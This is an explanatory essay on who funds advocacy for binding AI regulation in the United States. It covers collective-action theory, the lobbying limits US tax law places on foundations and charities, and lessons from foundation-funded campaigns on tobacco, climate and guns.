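# Who pays to argue for binding AI regulation: independent funders, frontier developers and the campaigns between them

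## Why companies rarely pay for rules that bind them, and who else can

Advocates for AI regulation brief officials, lobby, run public campaigns and spend money on elections to persuade governments to adopt laws on artificial intelligence. In the United States, much of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies have their own political budgets. Money also comes from a fairly small set of foundations and rich individuals who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. The largest philanthropic adviser among them is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it recommends comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari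 Tuna.

The dispute is mainly about binding rules, meaning legal obligations with a penalty for breach. Developers have also made voluntary commitments, but they can rewrite those. In *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps*, a September 2025 survey for the research group Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens complains that this has already happened, with a company failing to meet a requirement it set for itself and then removing it from its policy. Binding rules vary widely in strictness. A transparency law requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but sets no safety level they must reach. A stricter law could require outside tests before a release or stop a company from training a model at all.

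Some funders and advocates argue that independent money, from people who do not profit from the developers' products, should go first to work the developers will not pay for, and that advocacy for binding rules is the clearest case. This is called the comparative-advantage argument, though the label is a little loose, because the economic term is about relative costs and this argument is mostly about what would otherwise go unfunded. Developers already have the engineers, the models and a commercial reason to make AI systems reliable, so a foundation's dollar adds less to technical research than to a campaign for a law.

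Most of this case comes from Dickens, who writes that AI companies invest a good deal in safety research but spend their policy money mostly on opposing safety rules, and that philanthropists also favour technical research over policy. He says he made no serious attempt to measure the sums and has no background in policy, so this is one informed observer's impression. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, which supports researchers at nonprofits and universities, makes a similar argument about research in *The case for independent AI safety funding*. The paper acknowledges that the big labs have contributed significantly to the field, but argues that they still have an incentive to prefer the kinds of risk reduction that also improve their finances.

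Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. Binding rules on frontier AI would reduce the risk of catastrophe.
2. Frontier developers will not fund advocacy for those rules.
3. Advocacy changes what becomes law.
4. Independent money is available and fit for the purpose.

Each can be false while the others hold, and the sections below test each in turn.

The case that rules would reduce risk starts from a market failure. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argues in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) that executives who release a model early get most of the gains (profit, market share, glory) while the public bears most of the possible harm. He compares AI models to cars without seat belts and children's pajamas that catch fire. He thinks courts do not correct this imbalance, because a customer has to pay for ChatGPT but a bystander harmed by it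 will probably never collect from OpenAI. As a modest remedy, he proposes that a developer should have to check in with at least one other party before deploying a billion-dollar model. That party could be an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or a safety researcher with whistleblower protection.

Critics doubt that such rules would do more good than harm, a doubt AI safety funders call sign uncertainty. Dickens lists the usual reasons: slower AI means later medical advances, AI might help prevent other catastrophes, and rules that slow careful American companies could let careless ones elsewhere take the lead. He answers that even decades of delay would do little harm compared with extinction, and that people who study such risks commonly estimate that the danger from AI is ten to a hundred times that from all other sources combined. These replies will persuade only readers who already accept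 a sizeable risk of extinction. He says little about careless rivals, only that he believes they can be kept from taking the lead and that the possibility is a good reason to prefer global rules to national ones.

A commenter on Green-Lowe's essay objected that developers will adopt safety techniques that are not too expensive, since shareholder value is zero if the shareholders are all dead. Paying to invent those techniques therefore seemed to the commenter a better use of money than trying to outlobby an industry that will raise hundreds of billions of dollars. Green-Lowe agreed that industry will take up most good technical ideas soon after someone invents them, but he thinks too much policy money goes to research and too little to advocacy. Dickens infers that advocates cannot be far from a win because California's legislature passed SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill, before the governor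 vetoed it. That seems a lot to infer from one bill, particularly since a veto is one of the things opposing lobbyists work for.

### Who organizes and who stays home

The claim about developers rests on a theory that the economist Mancur Olson set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When everyone receives a benefit whether or not they helped to win it, each person does better by letting others do the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety rule would cost each of five developers $100 million a year and would be worth $5 a year to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $1.5 billion a year, three times what the companies would lose. Yet each company has reason to spend up to $100 million a year to stop the rule, while nobody in the public has reason to spend more than $5 a year to pass it. Even $5 is too much, since a person who gives nothing gets the same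 protection if the rule passes. The five companies can also free-ride on one another, but they can agree to share the expense more easily than 300 million people can.

Olson's reasoning explains why companies fight rules that cost them money, but they may still pay for rules that benefit them. The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because the state can do things for a firm that the firm cannot do for itself, such as keeping new competitors out. Politicians supply the rules in return for votes and money. Regulation that serves the firms it governs is usually called regulatory capture.

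In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle described how such rules find respectable supporters. In 1976 he had gone to work for a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics and to have industry on his side. But the industry representatives he met were sometimes afraid that he would succeed in removing a costly rule. His explanation takes its name from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, bootleggers support them because they sell more when the bars are shut, and regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer. Yandle also cites a provision in Magna Carta, obtained by London's weavers, that required all cloth in the realm to have London's dimensions. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he reported that economists and legal scholars had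 used the idea to explain subjects as far apart as antitrust and the North American trade agreement.

Yandle doesn't explain who pays the Baptists. They already had a church whose members gave money, whereas people who fear AI catastrophe have had no such institution. The political scientist Jack Walker surveyed several hundred national associations for an article published the same year, "The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America". He found that most citizen groups, which are open to anyone who shares a cause, had started with money from patrons (foundations, wealthy individuals, government agencies or other associations), and many still depended on it. This finding is the best general support for the idea that independent funders are the natural founders of an AI safety lobby. A less comfortable implication is that the causes with organized groups tend to be the ones patrons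 like.

### A firm that already does what the law would require

Stigler and Yandle together imply that a developer's attitude to a rule depends on how the rule compares with what the developer already does. In a hypothetical example, firm A spends 10 on safety and each of its rivals spends 2. A rule that requires everyone to spend 8 costs A nothing and costs each rival 6, so A may support it. A rule that requires 20 costs A another 10, so A may oppose it, even though each rival would have to spend another 18.

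Whether A opposes the stricter rule depends on how much it gains from its rivals' trouble. Call that gain *k* for each unit of cost the rule adds to every rival, and let *R* be the spending the rule requires. Up to *R* = 10, A already complies and its net gain is *k*(*R* − 2). Above 10 its net gain is *k*(*R* − 2) − (*R* − 10). As long as *k* is below 1, each further unit costs A more than it brings back, so A's gain is largest at exactly *R* = 10, the level it has already chosen for itself. With *k* at 0.25:

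| Spending the rule requires | Cost to A | Cost to each rival | A's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 6 | +1.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | +2.0 |
| 12 | 2 | 10 | +0.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 18 | −5.5 |

A's support runs out at a requirement of about 12.7. To favour the rule at 20, A would need a *k* above 0.56.

Developers can be expected to back rules that match their current practice or go slightly past it, and to resist rules that go well beyond it. A transparency law should therefore appeal to a developer that already publishes safety plans. But backing a rule costs less than paying for a campaign. A gains at most 2 from the rule, so it has no reason to spend more than 2 on getting it passed, while four rivals stand to lose 8 each, or 32 in total. On these numbers, A signs a letter of support and leaves others to pay for the campaign.

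Real developers may not behave like Firm A, because the example leaves out conviction, and some people who run AI companies say they fear the technology. A firm that expects a careless race to end in disaster, and that cannot afford to spend 20 alone, might welcome a law that makes everyone spend 20. In the example, A would gain from that law only if it reduced A's expected loss from disaster by more than 5.5. Anthropic, which gave the pro-regulation group Public First Action $20 million in seed money, is the obvious candidate for such a firm, or for one that wants a law requiring 10. A company's support for a rule can also fade. Yandle observed that new technology can leave companies constrained by rules that once protected them. If competition pushed A's own safety budget down to 5, the rule requiring 8 would start to cost it 3.

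### What US law lets each kind of donor buy

If developers will pay only for some rules, other donors have to pay for the rest, and US tax law limits how they can do it. Those limits depend largely on what counts as lobbying, which is narrower than advocacy. Tax law defines lobbying as communication that takes a position on specific legislation, whether it addresses lawmakers or their staff (direct lobbying) or asks the public to contact them (grassroots lobbying). Explaining to a congressional aide how AI models can fail, without mentioning any bill, is advocacy but not lobbying.

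Private foundations, which are charities with one or a few donors behind them, face the tightest limits. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* lists money spent on lobbying or on influencing a specific election as a taxable expenditure. The foundation owes 20 percent of the amount, according to the IRS, and a manager who knowingly and willfully agreed to it without reasonable cause owes 5 percent, up to $10,000. If the foundation does not correct the expenditure in time, it owes a second tax of 100 percent under section 4945 of the tax code, as reproduced by Tax Notes. A foundation that spent $1 million on lobbying for an AI bill would owe $200,000 at first and another $1 million if it did not correct the expenditure in time.

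Foundations can still support charities that lobby. According to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a grant for a public charity's general work is normally not taxable as long as the foundation does not earmark it for influencing legislation. In the IRS's example, a charity tells its funder that a small part of its work is trying to change state mental health law. The foundation owes no tax even if the charity later spends the grant on that lobbying.

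The law also limits how much a charity can spend on lobbying. Public charities are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct gifts to them, but they may not take part in election campaigns, as the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) explains. A charity can choose to have its lobbying limited by a sliding scale under section 501(h), which the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out. The scale allows 20 percent of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its exempt purposes, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of everything above $1.5 million. The total allowance is capped at $1 million, and under the Internal Revenue Code only a quarter of it may go to grassroots lobbying. Political Law Briefing (2026) gives the same rates and the same quarter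 limit in a June white paper.

Take a charity that spends $2 million a year. The first $1.5 million gives it an allowance of $225,000, and 5 percent of the remaining $500,000 adds $25,000. It may spend $250,000 on lobbying, of which at most $62,500 can go to asking the public to call their representatives. If it spent $350,000, it would owe a tax of 25 percent on the excess, or $25,000, and if it kept overspending across a four-year period it could lose its exemption. The scale is hard on large organizations:

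| Yearly spending | Lobbying cap | Cap as share of spending | Of which grassroots |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
| $2 million | $250,000 | 12.5% | $62,500 |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% | $250,000 |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% | $250,000 |

Donors who want more lobbying than this can give to a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit "social welfare" organization. According to the Congressional Research Service (2010), these groups may lobby without limit, and may also campaign in elections as long as campaigning and other non-exempt work are not their primary activity. However, gifts to them are not deductible. For a donor who saves 35 cents in tax on every dollar given to charity, giving $2 million to the charity above costs the same as giving $1.3 million to a 501(c)(4). The charity can spend $250,000 on lobbying, while the 501(c)(4) can spend all $1.3 million, about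 five times as much.

A private foundation cannot easily make that switch. Under the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, a foundation's grant to a 501(c)(4) triggers "expenditure responsibility": the foundation must see that the group spends the money solely for the stated purpose, collect full reports from it and report to the Treasury. The foundation would still be taxed on lobbying, so the grant must have another purpose, such as public education. Money that a donor has already put into a foundation is therefore poorly suited to lobbying, and the donor's personal money is much better suited. Companies can lobby in their own names and spend as much as they like.

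Donors can also try to influence elections through a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates and must disclose its donors. A 501(c)(4) need not name its donors to the public, so when it gives to a super PAC, voters see the nonprofit's name but not those of the people or companies behind it. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes Public First Action, which supports stricter rules, for giving this way. Build American AI, which argues for the federal rules that OpenAI prefers, and Innovation Council Action, which backs the Trump administration's approach, are also 501(c)(4)s that don't disclose their donors, but Transformer found that neither had yet given money to super PACs.

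## Before AI: foundation campaigns against the tobacco, fossil fuel and gun industries

Independent donors paid for campaigns to regulate the tobacco, fossil fuel and gun industries in the United States long before anyone asked them to fund campaigns for AI regulation. These earlier campaigns are probably the best evidence on whether such funding changes the law. Tobacco laws changed a great deal over about twenty years. The climate campaign spent money faster, and its main bill failed in 2010. Gun-control groups went without large donors for decades, and Congress passed a modest gun law in 2022.

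### Tobacco: research first, then coalitions

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health philanthropy, began funding work against tobacco use in 1991 and had spent nearly $700 million on it by 2009. Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report* (2013), a rough draft, takes that figure from evaluators the foundation hired. The researcher who wrote it searched the foundation's evaluations for proof that the money had changed policy.

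The movement began before the foundation joined it. According to the Bridgespan Group, which advises nonprofits, more than 500 municipalities had passed ordinances to protect nonsmokers by 1992. Nonsmokers' rights groups, funded largely by concerned citizens, had pressed for these laws alongside the big health charities.

The foundation began with research, putting $5 million in 1992 into studies of which government policies reduce smoking. One grant went to the economist Frank Chaloupka, who showed that higher prices reduced smoking among teenagers and young adults. Advocates used such research to argue for cigarette taxes. Another grant went to John Slade, who searched court documents, patents and industry newsletters for evidence that tobacco met the legal definition of a drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cited his commentary when it tried to regulate nicotine in 1996. Two larger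 research programs followed, at $38 million and $19.2 million, though the first also covered alcohol and illicit drugs. Together, the three programs equaled about 9 percent of the foundation's tobacco spending.

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation launched SmokeLess States in 1993 to fund coalitions of health charities and community groups, eventually in 48 states. Accounts of its cost range from $88 million to $104 million. From 2000, the coalitions had to work only on policy, mainly higher cigarette taxes, smoke-free workplaces and insurance coverage for people trying to quit. Because private foundations owe tax on money they spend on lobbying, the foundation required each coalition to raise matching money elsewhere, and the coalitions used that money to lobby.

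The foundation's other large grants created the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, a national organization meant to counter the industry's institute in Washington. The center received $20 million in 1996, $50 million in 1999 and a last grant of $14 million. The $50 million was one of the largest grants by any foundation that year, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tobacco Road Block* (2005). Other donors joined at the start, including the Annie E. Casey, Conrad N. Hilton and Henry J. Kaiser Family foundations, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy (1996) put the opening pool at $33 million. The center is now the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a charity with an affiliated 501(c)(4).

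Cigarette companies responded partly by accusing their opponents of illegal lobbying. The best documented complaints concern ASSIST, a 17-state program funded by the federal National Cancer Institute, rather than the foundation's grants. *Tobacco industry allegations of "illegal lobbying" and state tobacco control* (Bialous, Fox and Glantz, 2001) drew on interviews with the project managers in all 17 states. Complaints had a temporary chilling effect in the states the industry targeted. Managers in 11 of the 17 states reported some self-censorship, so the effect extended beyond the targeted states. Untargeted states also learned from the episode and prepared for similar complaints. A later review, *Intimidation against advocates and researchers*, found complaints to authorities in nine of its sources, eight of them about tobacco. Some of the American complaints came after the industry had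 won a policy change that made lobbying by state-funded groups illegal. Coalitions that lobbied with private matching money were presumably less vulnerable to such complaints.

By the time SmokeLess States ended in 2004, 35 participating states had raised their cigarette taxes, by an average of 51.3 cents a pack, and ten had passed smoke-free air laws. Eight coalitions had blocked or defeated preemption bills, which would have let a higher level of government override local rules. Smoking bans covered almost nobody in the United States in 1990, but by 2009 state and local workplace bans covered 57 percent of Americans.

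### Working out what the money did

A campaign works only if its money helps produce a law and the law changes behavior. The tobacco evaluations offer strong evidence that the laws changed behavior but weak evidence that campaign money helped produce them. Chaloupka (2011) used SimSmoke, a simulation of how smoking responds to policy, to estimate that tax increases, price increases from the industry's 1998 legal settlement with the states, and smoke-free laws left 5.3 million fewer Americans smoking in 2010 and averted 60,451 deaths from 1993 on. Higher prices accounted for 3.7 million of the reduction in smokers and smoke-free laws for 1.7 million, with a small overlap. These estimates would be the same whoever had persuaded the legislators, so they don't measure what the campaigns contributed.

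Evaluators tried several other methods too.

| Method | Use on tobacco | Finding | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Smoking with and without the new taxes, prices and bans | 5.3 million fewer smokers in 2010 | Whether the laws would have passed anyway |
| Comparison of states | Coalition funding against state laws | More laws overall where funding was higher and lasted, but no link to any particular law | With coalitions in 48 states, hardly any state was left to compare |
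| Before and after | Smoking among 7th and 8th graders in Tucson, Arizona, 1996 and 2000 | A fall from 20% to 13.1% | No control group |
| Trend | Adult smokers in 2009 against the number at 1990 smoking rates | 11.4 million fewer | Rates might have resumed their earlier fall without a campaign |

The evaluators also calculated that the foundation had paid $29 for each year of life saved. At that price, $700 million would have saved about 24 million years of life, or an impossible 400 years for each death averted by 2010. The calculation must therefore include the 2.1 million deaths that Chaloupka projected would be averted by 2063 if the new laws last. Counting only the deaths averted by 2010, at the same 11.5 years each, the price is about $1,000 per year of life. If the foundation deserved a tenth of the credit, it paid about $10,000, which is still cheap by the standards of American medicine.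 So it may have spent its money well even if it deserves little of the credit, though the money achieved nothing if the laws would have passed anyway.

Nobody has settled how much of the decline in smoking the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's campaigns caused. The foundation's *The Tobacco Campaigns* (2011) says that no one funder can be assigned a fair share of the results. Other causes played a large part. Cigarette consumption per person halved between 1960 and 2000, and much of that fall came before the foundation began working on tobacco. The American Legacy Foundation, created by the 1998 tobacco settlement, spent $100 million to $200 million a year on anti-smoking advertising. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Campaigning Against Tobacco* calls the decline since the mid-1960s quite steady. But smoking among high school students rose through most of the 1990s and then fell by about 40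 percent between 1997 and 2009, which is hard to call steady.

The Open Philanthropy draft criticizes the evaluations because they seldom explain how a coalition won a particular vote and few of them quote officials. It suggests following individual laws through the states and interviewing the people who passed them, a method political scientists call process tracing. This can show that a group drafted a clause or changed a senator's vote, but witnesses have reasons to flatter the group, and researchers must still guess what would have happened without it.

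Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), recommended that funders stop evaluating single campaigns, because policy fights are long, opponents adapt, and a good campaign may lose for reasons outside its control. They thought funders should judge the advocates over many years, as an investor judges a manager, by their reputation and their ability to change tactics. The weakness of this advice is that funders will tend to see their friends as good advocates.

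Frank Baumgartner and colleagues studied a broader sample in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington for four years and found that the richer side was only slightly more likely to win. On most of the issues policy did not change, which favors funders trying to stop a law over those trying to pass one.

Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, started the Bloomberg Initiative to Reduce Tobacco Use in 2006 with $125 million and had committed more than $1.5 billion by 2023. It promotes MPOWER, a World Health Organization package that includes higher taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws. *Global smoking-related deaths averted due to MPOWER policies* covers 126 countries, where smoking fell from 24.7 percent of people in 2005 to 22.2 percent in 2015. Each additional policy that a country brought to the highest level was associated with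 a drop of 0.94 percentage points, after controlling for region and income. This is evidence that the policies work, but it doesn't show whether Bloomberg's money caused governments to adopt them. His money mattered more visibly in a legal dispute. When Philip Morris International brought a claim against Uruguay over its cigarette warnings in 2010, Bloomberg helped pay for the defense, and Uruguay won in 2016.

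### Philip Morris asks for regulation

Philip Morris fought the FDA's claim to authority over cigarettes to the Supreme Court. In February 2000, while the case was still undecided, the company announced that it was open to some regulation. Over the next nine years it became the most important corporate supporter of a law to give the agency that power.

Internal documents made public through litigation record many of Philip Morris's reasons for seeking government regulation. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, concluded from these documents that the company wanted to repair a reputation that was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. It also hoped to change the litigation it faced. Its market research found that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes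 can be safe, according to UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005).

When a 2000 draft bill left out federal protection from damages claims under state law, Philip Morris's chief lobbyist told congressional staff that he would do everything in his power to kill any bill like it, according to *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker 2009). The company met with legislators' staff, helped write legislation, and sometimes criticized a bill in public while rallying support for it in private, so as not to seem to be dictating terms.

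Philip Morris's rivals opposed the bill. Philip Morris had about half the US market, while R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard together had about 38 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009). Its analysts thought the two might fear that limits on advertising would lock in the leader's share, because smokers who see fewer advertisements fall back on brands they already know. Oneindia (2007) reported that some people called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", and a tobacco analyst told the outlet that Reynolds didn't want to be stuck at 10 percent of the market with Camel. A spokesman for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids conceded to Investor's Business Daily that the bill could strengthen Philip Morris's position, but still thought the FDA needed the power.

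Philip Morris therefore looks much like the hypothetical firm A, which backs a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself. Its rivals lost a way to win customers, and they could not have avoided that loss by spending more on compliance.

The House passed the bill by 298 votes to 112 in April 2009, and it became law that June. The law gave the FDA authority over the manufacture and marketing of cigarettes and required larger, graphic warnings. It barred the agency from banning cigarettes or reducing nicotine to zero, and exempted menthol from a ban on flavorings. Reynolds, Lorillard and four other companies sued. Philip Morris is not among the plaintiffs named in the FDA's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2009).

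Public health advocates split over the bargain. In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) acknowledged that the law had strengths, including the repeal of federal preemption of state and local rules on cigarette marketing. But they objected that it preempted state standards for the product itself, put nonvoting industry representatives on the scientific advisory committee, and required regulators to consider "technical achievability" and smuggling, which gave companies grounds for years of lawsuits. They argued that earlier deals had gone badly. The 1965 law that put warnings on cigarette packs also stopped states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising. When advocates helped take cigarette commercials off television in 1970, the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to air in reply disappeared too. They contrasted these deals with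 smoke-free flights, which Congress required despite fierce industry opposition.

The critics also thought the timing was wrong. Advocates had negotiated the basic terms when Republicans seemed likely to dominate government for years, and did not reopen them after the 2008 election. The large House majority may mean that advocates could have asked for more, or it may equally reflect the biggest cigarette company's support for the bill. The critics' case gained some support in January 2025, when the Trump administration withdrew a ban on menthol cigarettes that the FDA had proposed in 2022.

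### Climate: a bargain among insiders

In 2007 six foundations, including Hewlett, Packard and Joyce, published *Design to Win*, a plan for climate philanthropy written by consultants. The consultants looked for the places where money could prevent the most emissions and proposed that donors give about $600 million more each year. The plan centered on a price on carbon through cap-and-trade, in which a government limits total emissions, issues permits up to the limit and lets companies trade them. The Hewlett Foundation then pledged $500 million over five years to ClimateWorks, a new organization that would carry out the plan worldwide.

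Some companies were already negotiating for a climate law. The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) began in January 2007 with ten companies, including General Electric, DuPont, Duke Energy and BP America, and four environmental groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. The members agreed on a joint blueprint and took it to Congress in January 2009. The resulting House bill, known as Waxman-Markey, would at first have given away roughly 85 percent of emissions permits, lowering costs for companies that would otherwise have had to buy them. It passed by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the alliance in February 2010, and that July Senate leaders gave up on a climate bill without a vote.

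The political scientist Theda Skocpol gave the best-known explanation in *Naming the Problem* (2013). In her view, the environmental groups assumed that a deal between business and green leaders would win over moderate Republicans and that advertising would build enough public support. But Republican voters and politicians had been turning against climate action since about 2007, and the alliance had no organized members in the states who could punish a senator for voting no. She contrasted this with the campaign for health reform, which the same Congress passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, had organizers across the country who pressed wavering Democrats and kept going when insiders were ready to settle. She wanted the next climate bill to sell all its permits and send the money to citizens in equal shares, so that ordinary people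 would have a reason to defend it.

Her example contrasts two uses of large gifts, rather than showing grassroots money defeating patrons' money. Atlantic Philanthropies gave Health Care for America Now more than $25 million. The foundation was based in Bermuda, so the American tax on foundation lobbying did not apply to it.

Critics had other explanations. The climate writer Joseph Romm blamed President Obama for putting health care first and doing little for the climate bill. He also blamed the Senate's 60-vote threshold and poor press coverage. Democrats from coal and manufacturing states had reasons to vote no that field organizers might not have overcome, and a health law gives people benefits sooner than a climate law does. With only two bills to compare, nobody can say how much of the difference came from organizing. The insider strategy did get the climate bill through the House.

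Matthew Nisbet, a communication scholar, questioned another explanation, that the environmental side had too little money. In *Climate Shift* (2011) he estimated that national environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy work in 2009, while conservative think tanks, advocacy groups and industry associations spent $259 million. He also examined 1,246 grants worth about $368 million that nine foundations made from 2008 to 2010. Much of this money went to the goals in *Design to Win*. He thought the plan treated climate change as a technical problem that a carbon price would solve, and neglected technology policy, adaptation and local organizing.

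Romm and others attacked Nisbet's spending comparison. The environmental groups' totals included public education and other charitable work, and their lobbying was much smaller than the industry's. The Center for Responsive Politics counted $175 million in lobbying by oil and gas companies in 2009 and $22.4 million by environmental groups. Nisbet's lobbying totals were closer, at $229 million for the bill's supporters and $272 million for its opponents, because he included all lobbying by companies that backed the bill. General Electric's lobbying on every other subject therefore counted as support for cap-and-trade. Robert Brulle, a sociologist who had reviewed the report, asked Nisbet to take his name off it. The objections weaken the claim that the two sides were evenly matched, but they leave the analysis of the foundations' grants mostly intact.

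*The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, 2019) estimates that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. The study used changes in share prices as the bill's prospects rose and fell to identify which companies expected to gain or lose from it, then compared those expectations with the companies' lobbying. Companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively. These results depend on a model of how lobbying works and on traders having read the bill correctly, but they suggest that corporate allies such as those in USCAP help less than their budgets imply.

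Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, a large climate law, in August 2022. It relied on subsidies and tax credits instead of a cap on emissions, so it offered companies money rather than imposing costs on them. Even so, Congress cut back many of the credits in July 2025.

### Guns: patrons arrive late

For decades, majorities of Americans told pollsters they favored stricter gun laws, but few joined a campaign for them. Kristin Goss's *Disarmed* (2006) compares gun control with movements that did mobilize people, including the one against smoking, and attributes the difference partly to gun control's lack of patrons. Anti-smoking groups had help from government health agencies, big charities and later foundations, while allies of the gun lobby in Congress kept federal agencies out of gun control. In the 1970s, Congress barred the Consumer Product Safety Commission from regulating firearms.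 In 1996 it forbade the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to use injury-research money to promote gun control, and cut $2.6 million from the agency's budget, the amount the agency had been spending on gun research.

Goss also thought the advocates had chosen a poor strategy. They presented gun control as a question of crime, which people tend to leave to experts and the police, and they asked for sweeping national laws that were unlikely to pass. Groups that win small local victories give members a reason to stay. Many state legislatures blocked this approach by passing bills that preempted local gun laws, the kind of bill that the tobacco coalitions worked to defeat.

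The Joyce Foundation in Chicago, one of the few early funders, began paying for gun violence research and policy groups in 1993. Its support mattered more after federal research money dried up. Gun-rights supporters accused it of buying scholarship. Their favorite example was a 2000 law review symposium it helped to fund, whose contributors rejected the view that the Second Amendment protects an individual right to own guns. The Supreme Court adopted that view in 2008. Joyce's money kept gun violence research going, much as the tobacco foundation's had helped to build a research field, but for years there was no strong campaign to put the findings to use.

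In 2006 Bloomberg and Boston's mayor founded Mayors Against Illegal Guns. In December 2012, after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, Shannon Watts started a Facebook group that became Moms Demand Action. The following April, a Senate amendment to extend background checks failed with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. The two organizations combined as Everytown for Gun Safety in 2014, with $50 million from Bloomberg. This gave the gun control cause the patron and volunteers that Goss had found it lacked. The National Rifle Association and its allies fought back with election money and a membership built up over a much longer time.

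Large gifts did not guarantee a win, even where conditions were favorable. In 2016 Everytown provided most of the funding for campaigns for ballot measures in Nevada and Maine that would require background checks on private gun sales. Nevada's measure passed by less than one percentage point, and Maine's failed by about four.

Then in May 2022 gunmen killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo and 21 at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. Within five weeks Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, with 15 Republican votes in the Senate. It tightened checks on buyers under 21 and helped states pay for programs such as red-flag laws, which let courts remove guns from dangerous people, but it left out universal background checks. Everytown had spent eight years organizing. The National Rifle Association, which opposed the bill, had been weakened by scandal and a failed bankruptcy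 filing, and the bill did less than the 2013 amendment on private sales would have done. I know of no evaluation that separates the effects of these causes. The timing shows only that the shootings determined when Congress acted.

### Money, time and members

Higher annual spending did not bring better results. The tobacco foundation spent about $37 million a year over 19 years. The nine climate foundations spent about $123 million a year over three years and did not get the law they wanted. Steady funding over a long period seems to have achieved more than a short burst timed to one bill, partly because an organization that survives a defeat can try again at the next opportunity. The tobacco coalitions also faded when their grants ended, so a funder has to expect to keep paying.

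These campaigns were slow. The FDA law came 18 years after the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's first tobacco grants. A federal climate law came 15 years after *Design to Win*, but it was a different kind of law from the one the report had recommended. The 2022 gun law came 16 years after the mayors' group formed.

The effect of membership is harder to judge. Tobacco control had local citizens' groups before it had large donors, the climate alliance had few organized members, and the gun movement won its first federal success in decades after it gained both members and large donors. This fits Skocpol's and Goss's arguments that members matter. But the causes with members also had visible victims, and three American cases are not enough to tell whether the members or the victims mattered. At the time of the FDA law, the government attributed more than 400,000 deaths a year to tobacco, and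 many campaigners had watched a relative die.

A handful of frontier developers dominate AI, much as three companies sold almost nine in ten American cigarettes. This concentration lets the industry organize easily, but it also means that one large company can change the politics by changing sides. Unlike the tobacco campaigners, funders who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years cannot plan on an 18-year campaign, and a law that takes that long may regulate products that are no longer sold.

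The other difference is the role of victims. Since 2024, parents who blame chatbots for their children's suicides have sued Character.AI and OpenAI, and they have some of the public standing that bereaved parents have in the gun debate. But their cases concern consumer products. The catastrophe that most AI safety funders fear has not happened, so there are no survivors to organize, and the protest groups formed since 2023 have had to recruit people by warning about it.

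## 2015 to 2022: Open Philanthropy funds research before advocacy

Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk in 2015, when very few donors did. Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each ran on about $1 million a year. Open Philanthropy chose not to push for AI laws, though it would have faced little organized opposition. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015), its brief investigation of the field, said that "advocating for regulation would be premature" because the risks and policy options were still poorly understood.

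The staff also asked whether their funding might accidentally lead to bad regulation, and guessed that it would more likely help prevent it. They reasoned that governments might regulate even without good advice, and that careful study would help them regulate only where needed. They also thought people would see less need for rules if computer scientists seemed to take the risks seriously. In 2015 Open Philanthropy counted this lower demand for rules as a point in favor of technical research, whereas Dickens and Green-Lowe now want donors to create demand for rules.

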